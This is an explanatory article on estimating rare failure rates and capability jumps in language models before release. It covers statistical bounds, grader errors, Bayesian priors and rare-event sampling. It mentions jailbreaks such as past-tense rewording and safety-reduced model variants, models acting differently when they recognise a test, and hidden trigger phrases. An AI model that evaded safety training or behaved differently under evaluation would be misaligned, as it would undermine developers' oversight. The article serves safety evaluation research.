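# Predicting rare failures and capability jumps in large AI models before deployment

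## What can surprise developers after release

In pre-deployment testing, developers measure an AI model's behaviour and abilities before releasing it or using it internally. They run the model on standard sets of questions and tasks, and have specialists try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous abilities before deployment, and that no test can anticipate every way a model may fail.

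Rare failures and capability jumps can surprise developers after a model's release. A rare failure is an unwanted behaviour so infrequent that it probably won't appear in a test of practical size. A capability jump is a gain in ability well above the trend from earlier or smaller models. Both stem from how developers build and run language models.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a string of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which developers usually set them.

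In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weits so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. They track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text before any later training. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69.

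Post-training turns this predictor of text into a model that answers questions. Developers train the model on queries paired with ideal responses. They also reward outputs that score well when judged by a second model or checked by a program against the right answer, and they train the model to avoid certain harmful responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that post-training makes those outputs improbable but not impossible.

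The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the query and on everything before it:

p(answer | query) = p(token 1 | query) × p(token 2 | query, token 1) × …

Suppose an answer becomes harmful only if the model samples three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and the rest of the answer is close to certain. The model will then produce the harmful answer about once in a million attempts.

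To write an answer, the computer repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. A complete output sampled this way is called a rollout, as is a complete sequence of actions when the model uses tools. Two rollouts from the same query can differ because the draws differ. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour likely tokens. At temperature zero, the computer always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

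A model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which an open model was asked for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because of rounding. A server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Adding in a different order gives slightly different sums, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. After Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that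 batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A single acceptable answer is therefore weak evidence about a query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled for a fixed query shows a given behaviour. In the Feynman experiment, the elicitation probability of "New York City" was about 0.8%. Developers can estimate it by sampling many outputs for the query and counting how many show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, even jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that the model refused nearly every time.

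To count failures, developers need a grader, which is a person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure. A grader can be very simple. Jones and colleagues tested whether outputs gave useful instructions for making chlorine gas by checking for the word "bleach". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Graders make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure.

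### The same model over many more queries

One problem is predicting what an unchanged model will do over far more queries than anyone tested. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues, while models in use process billions a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier.

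Take a failure with a probability of one in a million per query. The chance that it appears at least once in a test of 10,000 queries is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the developer sees a clean result. Over a billion queries, however, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000. At ChatGPT's volume of June 2025 that would mean some 2,600 failures a day. To have even a 50% chance of seeing the failure once, the developer would need to test about 693,000 queries.

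A thousand clumsy replies in a billion may be tolerable, but giving the most dangerous kinds of help even once could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world.

The calculation assumes that test queries and real queries come independently from the same distribution. It also uses a single failure rate, which is the average of the elicitation probability over all queries in that distribution. The average can be the same whether every query has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong or one query in a million goes wrong every time and the rest never do. Drawing many rollouts from each test query could in principle expose a weakness that all queries share, but it would not reveal a rare bad query that was missing from the test. Once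 a user has found such a query, others can copy it, so the failures would no longer arrive independently or at the old rate.

### A model that nobody has measured

The other problem is predicting what a model will be able to do before it has been tested, or even built. There are no rollouts to count, so the developer must judge from measurements of earlier or smaller models, often before committing the money to develop the new one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

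*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is an early explanation of why such surprises are hard to predict. Pretraining loss falls very predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size together. It follows a power law, so the measurements lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude. Particular abilities may improve less smoothly. In GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing yields 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

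A model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task accounts for very little of that text. If the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in 100,000 of the held-out text, a larger model that cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero lowers the overall loss by only 0.00005. The model has gone from failing at these sums to getting them all right, but nobody watching the loss curve would notice.

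The change in addition scores may have been less sudden than it looks. The two largest GPT-3 models differ more than thirteenfold in size, with no measurement in between, and researchers still dispute how far such jumps reflect the way a test is scored. Even so, a developer who had only the smaller models' near-zero trend to go by would have had little reason to expect 80%.

Some abilities surprise developers because no one had looked for them. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a use they consider wrong. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Accuracy and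 bias both grew with model size. The problem here was the lack of earlier measurements from which to draw a trend, more than an abrupt jump.

Model size was the natural basis for predicting capabilities in 2022, but it is less useful now. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, and a forecast based only on size or pretraining loss doesn't account for that difference.

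### Four reasons why a test can mislead

Even when the candidate model is finished and available for testing, its results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, for any of four reasons:

- The test has too few samples to contain the failure.
- The test inputs differ from those that users send, often because developers wrote them by hand or picked them for being difficult.
- The model behaves differently under test, for example because it recognises the test as one.
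- The system that people use differs from the one that the developer tested, in its tools, its filters, its standing instructions or its hardware.

A larger test addresses only the shortage of samples, so a million queries of the wrong kind can still miss a failure that ordinary users run into within a day. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. They also report that models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

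Developers can easily overlook differences between the tested system and the released one because the model is the same in both. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A test of the model alone leaves out the rest of the system. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that even changing the batch size, the number of graphics processors or their version can significantly alter a model's responses. In models that reason at length before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, and less from changes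 in what users asked.

### Bounds, estimates and forecasts

Developers can express a test result in several ways, including as a bound or an estimate, and these are easy to confuse. A bound limits the failure rate at a stated confidence, such as "at most 3 failures per 10,000 queries, with 95% confidence". A test with no failures can support a bound, but the true rate may lie anywhere below it. An estimate gives the rate's likely value. If a grader finds 35 failures in 100,000 randomly chosen replies, the estimate is 35 per 100,000. If the grader finds none, the estimate is zero, which is of little use when the test was too small to catch the failure.

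A forecast predicts a value for a larger scale or a later model. Jones and colleagues, for instance, measured elicitation probabilities on 900 queries and used them to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Unlike bounds and estimates for the tested population, a forecast assumes that a pattern in the measured range continues outside it. Anthropic likens the method to taking a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer give little warning of the drop.

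Forecasts have the advantage that later measurements can prove them wrong. Williams and colleagues finalized their predicted rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates measured in real use, then published both.

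## What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer draws n queries at random from the query distribution, runs the candidate model once on each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, one query passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

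For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.000998 and the approximation is 0.001. The model may therefore still fail once in 1,000 queries, or about a million times a day if it receives a billion queries daily.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible per billion queries |
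|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A test without failures gives no lower bound above zero for the failure rate, because the exact binomial interval starts at zero when no sampled output is harmful (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. A run without failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass all of AdvBench 94.9% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29,956 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

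A test without failures is strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

### Graders that miss failures

The bound assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the developer sees failures at a rate of sp, and the chance of a clean result rises to (1 − sp)ⁿ. The bound becomes

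(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or roughly 3/(sn).

If a grader catches half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 500. The bound rises to 1 in 100 if the grader catches only a tenth.

Developers can measure s, the share of failures that the grader catches, by running the grader on known failures. If it catches all 20 of them, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. But this bound applies only to the kinds of failure that somebody has already recognised. If the grader never detects some other kind, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean tests can bound how often it occurs.

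A grader's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for s, the share of failures it catches. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but has an s of zero. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that puts an upper confidence bound on a language-model judge's error rate, counting only the cases the method selects for it. That bound is useful for many purposes, but a low error rate doesn't show that s is high.

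### Tests that repeat one another

Test suites often contain families of prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then count as about 880 independent tests, and the bound loosens to about 1 in 290. If all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests count as only 120, and the bound is about 1 in 40. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

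Trials are extremely dependent on one another when a skilled attacker adapts each prompt to the last reply. Kaur would count a hundred such prompts from one expert as a single trial. Sampling several responses to the same prompt also makes results harder to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. It did not give the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

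All these bounds hold only for queries drawn from the same distribution as the test queries. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those user queries represent ordinary use, and the suites may be closer to what real attackers send.

### Aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars

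Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

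One way to save time is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes more testing and brings less improvement.

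Redundancy seems to offer a larger gain. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which is the rate that was too low to measure to begin with. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same objection applies when a developer multiplies the miss rate of a model's safety training by the miss rate of an output filter to estimate how often both will miss.

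Littlewood and Strigini also derive a rule for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge. After a system has run for some time without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. For a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, the system must already have run for a billion hours without one.

Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because developers can run huge numbers of queries in parallel. The 3 billion clean tests in the last row of the table are only slightly more than the number of messages sent in a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. A large company could perhaps afford the computing, but it would have to start again after every change to the model and trust its grader on all 3 billion outputs. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes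 this shift in conventional software, where faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the mechanism that judges the outputs mattered more.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how many miles of testing would show that a self-driving fleet is as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

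Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since accumulated mileage on this scale by carrying passengers. It reached 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Well before then, it had driven enough to support conclusions about more common events. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower than that of human drivers. Because Waymo gathered this evidence by deploying its taxis, the evidence could not have informed the decision to deploy them.

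### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The prior must contain real information to help much. If testers treat all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), almost the same as the bound without a prior.

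A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of a developer's n earlier products met their reliability targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors only for beliefs that they can defend. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe an assessor who has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and who wants to show that it is below a looser limit b. Many priors fit that one belief. The method picks the least favourable, which places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at b, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the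 tests. After n clean tests the assessor's confidence that the rate is below b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The formula requires about 20,500 clean tests, compared with 29,956 without a prior. An assessor who is 50% sure needs about 32,700, so with a method this cautious, a weak belief doesn't reduce the testing needed. After just 3,000 clean tests, the first assessor's confidence rises from 75% to 80%. Nearly all of that 80% comes from the initial belief, so that belief must rest on good evidence.

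Details of a prior that look harmless can change how many tests an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared two assessors who want to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 requests. The first uses a prior in which every failure rate is equally likely, and needs 4,602 tests without a failure. The second accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

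Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. The successes might mean that the system is reliable, but they might also mean that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the grader is missing failures. If an assessor gives the last two explanations some initial probability and rules out a perfect system, those explanations become more plausible as the successes accumulate. If the assessor allows for a perfect system, confidence levels off instead of falling. Salako and Zhao allow for perfection in simple reactor-protection software but not in self-driving cars, because the cars depend on machine learning. Language models do too, so assessors should also rule out perfection for them.

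### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

When a test does turn up failures, their variety gives a clue to what it missed. I. J. Good published a method for using that clue in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next output will be of a type not yet seen is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of outputs).

Suppose a grader finds 40 failures in 10,000 outputs and sorts them by type. Twenty-five are invented citations, nine are wrong drug doses, two are leaks of private data, and the other four are each a different type. All the acceptable outputs count as one more type. Four types have appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next output will show a new type of failure is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 400,000 failures on the first day of types not seen in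 the test.

If one of the 10,000 outputs is picked at random, its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the four singletons, which has a probability of 4 in 10,000. The method works because a new output is in almost the same position, so the probability that its type is missing from the sample is about the same.

The estimate depends on how finely the grader divides failures into types, because splitting "wrong drug doses" by drug would produce more types seen only once. It also gives the combined probability of the unseen types, but not their number or how much harm they could do. If no type has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is no more reassuring than a clean test. A bound is safer in that case, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds on the probability of the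 most probable type missing from a sample.

### Conformal risk control

Developers can also reduce failures by withholding answers that look risky. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing how cautious to be. Suppose a program gives every answer a risk score, and the system releases only answers that score below a threshold. The developer collects n calibration examples, labels the harmful answers among them, and chooses the most permissive threshold for which

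(harmful answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable risk. With 999 examples and an α of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful answers. The probability that the system releases a harmful answer to the next query is then no more than 1%, averaged over the random choice of calibration examples and query. This holds for any distribution of queries and however poor the risk score is, though a poor score will force the system to withhold many harmless answers.

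The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the calibration examples and the new query are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new query is then no more likely to let a harmful answer through than any calibration example, and the added 1 in the numerator accounts for the case where it does. Even if no harmful answer gets through during calibration, α cannot go below 1/(n + 1), so 3,000 examples can support a risk of 1 in 3,001 at best.

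Several recent methods for language models replace this average guarantee with an exact binomial bound at a chosen confidence level. In *COIN* (2025), a model answers a question only if its uncertainty is low enough, and the bound limits the share of wrong answers among those it gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its procedure returns an empty result if no threshold meets the target. The rule of three applies to these methods too, so a developer would need about 3 million accepted answers without an error to show that the error rate among accepted answers is below one in a million.

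The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change, because new queries are not exchangeable with the calibration examples. Suppose one calibration query in 1,000 used a trick that gives harmful answers a low risk score. If the trick spreads until one query in 20 uses it, a system with the same threshold will release such answers 50 times as often. To restore the guarantee, the developer must label queries from the new distribution, which do not exist until the change has begun. Even if the inputs do not change, the guarantee covers only the average risk over all queries, and the risk may be far higher for one language or subject.

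*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) contrasts conformal guarantees with extrapolation. Conformal guarantees hold at the scale of the calibration data. Extrapolation predicts risk at a much larger scale, but it has to assume a particular shape for the rarest failures.

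## Estimating the probability of a rare output

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but gives no useful estimate of it, and measuring a low rate directly takes many outputs. If a failure has probability p and a tester samples n outputs, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np) times the true rate. For a one-in-a-million failure, reducing that error to 10% requires generating and grading 100 million outputs.

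Physicists and engineers often estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples by making the event happen more often than it naturally would, then correcting for the increase. Since 2024, researchers have adapted several of these techniques to language models.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a substitute distribution q, in which the failure is common, instead of from the model's own distribution p. The grader marks each output x with h(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester then weights each output by how much more or less likely it is under the model than under the substitute, and averages over all k samples:

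estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The weights cancel the effect of the substitution. If the substitute produces an output 1,000 times as often as p would, that output counts as only a thousandth of an output, so the average over many runs equals the failure probability under p.

The answer described earlier turns harmful only if the model picks three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the true probability of a harmful answer is one in a million. If a substitute picks each of those tokens half the time, it gives the harmful answer in one attempt out of eight, and each harmful answer has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. With 130 harmful answers among 1,000 samples, the estimate is 130 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or 1.04 in a million, with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million answers to be as precise.

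The estimate becomes unreliable when the substitute rarely or never produces one of the model's harmful answers. Suppose the same query has a second harmful answer, which the model gives four times in a million attempts and the substitute gives once in 100,000. The true probability of a harmful answer is then five in a million. A run of 1,000 samples has a 99% chance of missing the second answer. When it does, the estimate stays near one in a million, with the same small apparent error. In the other 1% of runs, the second answer appears with a weight of 0.4 and raises the estimate to about 400 in a million, 80 times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low. If the substitute can never produce the second answer, even the average is too low.

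The substitute must therefore give some probability to everything the model can produce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by blending the model's own probabilities into the substitute's at every token. This satisfies the mathematical condition but helps little in a run with few samples, because a failure that gets its probability only from the model's share is still about as rare as it is under the model alone.

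The ideal substitute would be the model itself restricted to harmful outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so one sample would give the exact answer. But building this substitute requires already knowing that probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains the problem for text generated one token at a time. A perfect guide would give, after each token, the probability that the finished output will be harmful. Before the first token, that is the probability the tester wants to find.

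### Rare tokens from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a small language model's next token would be one particular token. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and ran them at temperature zero so that only the input was random. Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, and nearly all of its tokens were drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text, Python code or hexadecimal digits.

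Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true rates. They picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,500 inputs, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. One uses gradients to estimate how changing an input token would alter the target token's score, then makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score. This lets it find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The random walk did better on the four-layer model, while the simpler method did better on the one-layer model.

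Another approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without searching for inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, on 65,536 ordinary inputs. They split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. This treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its estimates improved at first but levelled off before matching those of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limits its accuracy.

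They remained interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. The function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that yields a particular string is computationally infeasible, so a method that has to find one will estimate the string's probability as zero, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A search could fail in the same way on a model with a secret trigger phrase, though extrapolation would help only if the activations on ordinary inputs contained some trace of the trigger. Other researchers are trying to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights without running it on any inputs.

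### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tackle the same single-token problem with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score s that rises as the event gets closer, with the event itself occurring when s reaches some value τ. For intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < τ,

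P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ the last level before τ).

If an event requires ten steps, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability is one in 10 billion, but each step is easy to measure.

Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. For each set, they measure the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They choose a threshold for this gap that about 40% of the sets pass, discard the rest, and copy the remaining sets until there are 2,000 again. They then change each copy in 900 small random steps, keeping its gap above the threshold, so that the copies spread out. They repeat the process with a higher threshold each round. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 0.7 in a billion.

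The random steps have to stay among plausible activations, so Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations they observed. Using a normal distribution instead typically made the error during tuning about five times as large. Even with the heavy-tailed distribution, the steps can reach activations that no real input would produce.

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on how researchers score them. The table gives average errors on the four-layer model. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

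| Method | Wu and Hilton, after a correction | Parulekar and Liu, even penalties | Parulekar and Liu, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Activation extrapolation | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The first and last columns use almost the same formula, yet importance sampling is best in one and worst in the other. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's error is

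p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu used unadjusted estimates and changed the formula so that an estimate of zero gives a large but finite loss. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, which greatly increased its average loss. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the code for activation extrapolation, which improved that method's results. Their comparison is closer to practice, because a developer facing a real rare failure has no true probabilities to fit a curve to.

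Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, which is an advantage when underestimates are worse than overestimates. A developer screening out catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer it for that reason. Splitting gives estimates that are closer to the true rates on average but vary more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu present their own estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Even the "true" rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%.

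### Less safe variants of a model

A developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of eliciting a harmful answer to a fixed query, which is closer to a real safety failure.

They first show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

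Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the same model as the substitute distribution. They make it by altering the model's activations as it runs so that it refuses less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever write those answers, which makes the weights vary widely. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. One remedy is to let the variant write only the beginning of the answer and the original model write the rest, because the ratio for every later token is then exactly 1. Angell and colleagues tested different settings on a tenth of the requests and used the best combination for all of them.

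With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for two milder faults, telling users what they want to hear and inventing facts. The reduction in samples was greater for the first, which was rarer.

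Angell and colleagues could confirm these savings only where ordinary sampling also found failures, and they excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Some of their estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't show whether an estimate that low is right, or whether the variant missed the most likely way of failing.

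Even an accurate estimate may hold for only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. On a subset of the requests, with 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% in their original wording and 61% in the worst rewording of each.

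### Extrapolating between two models

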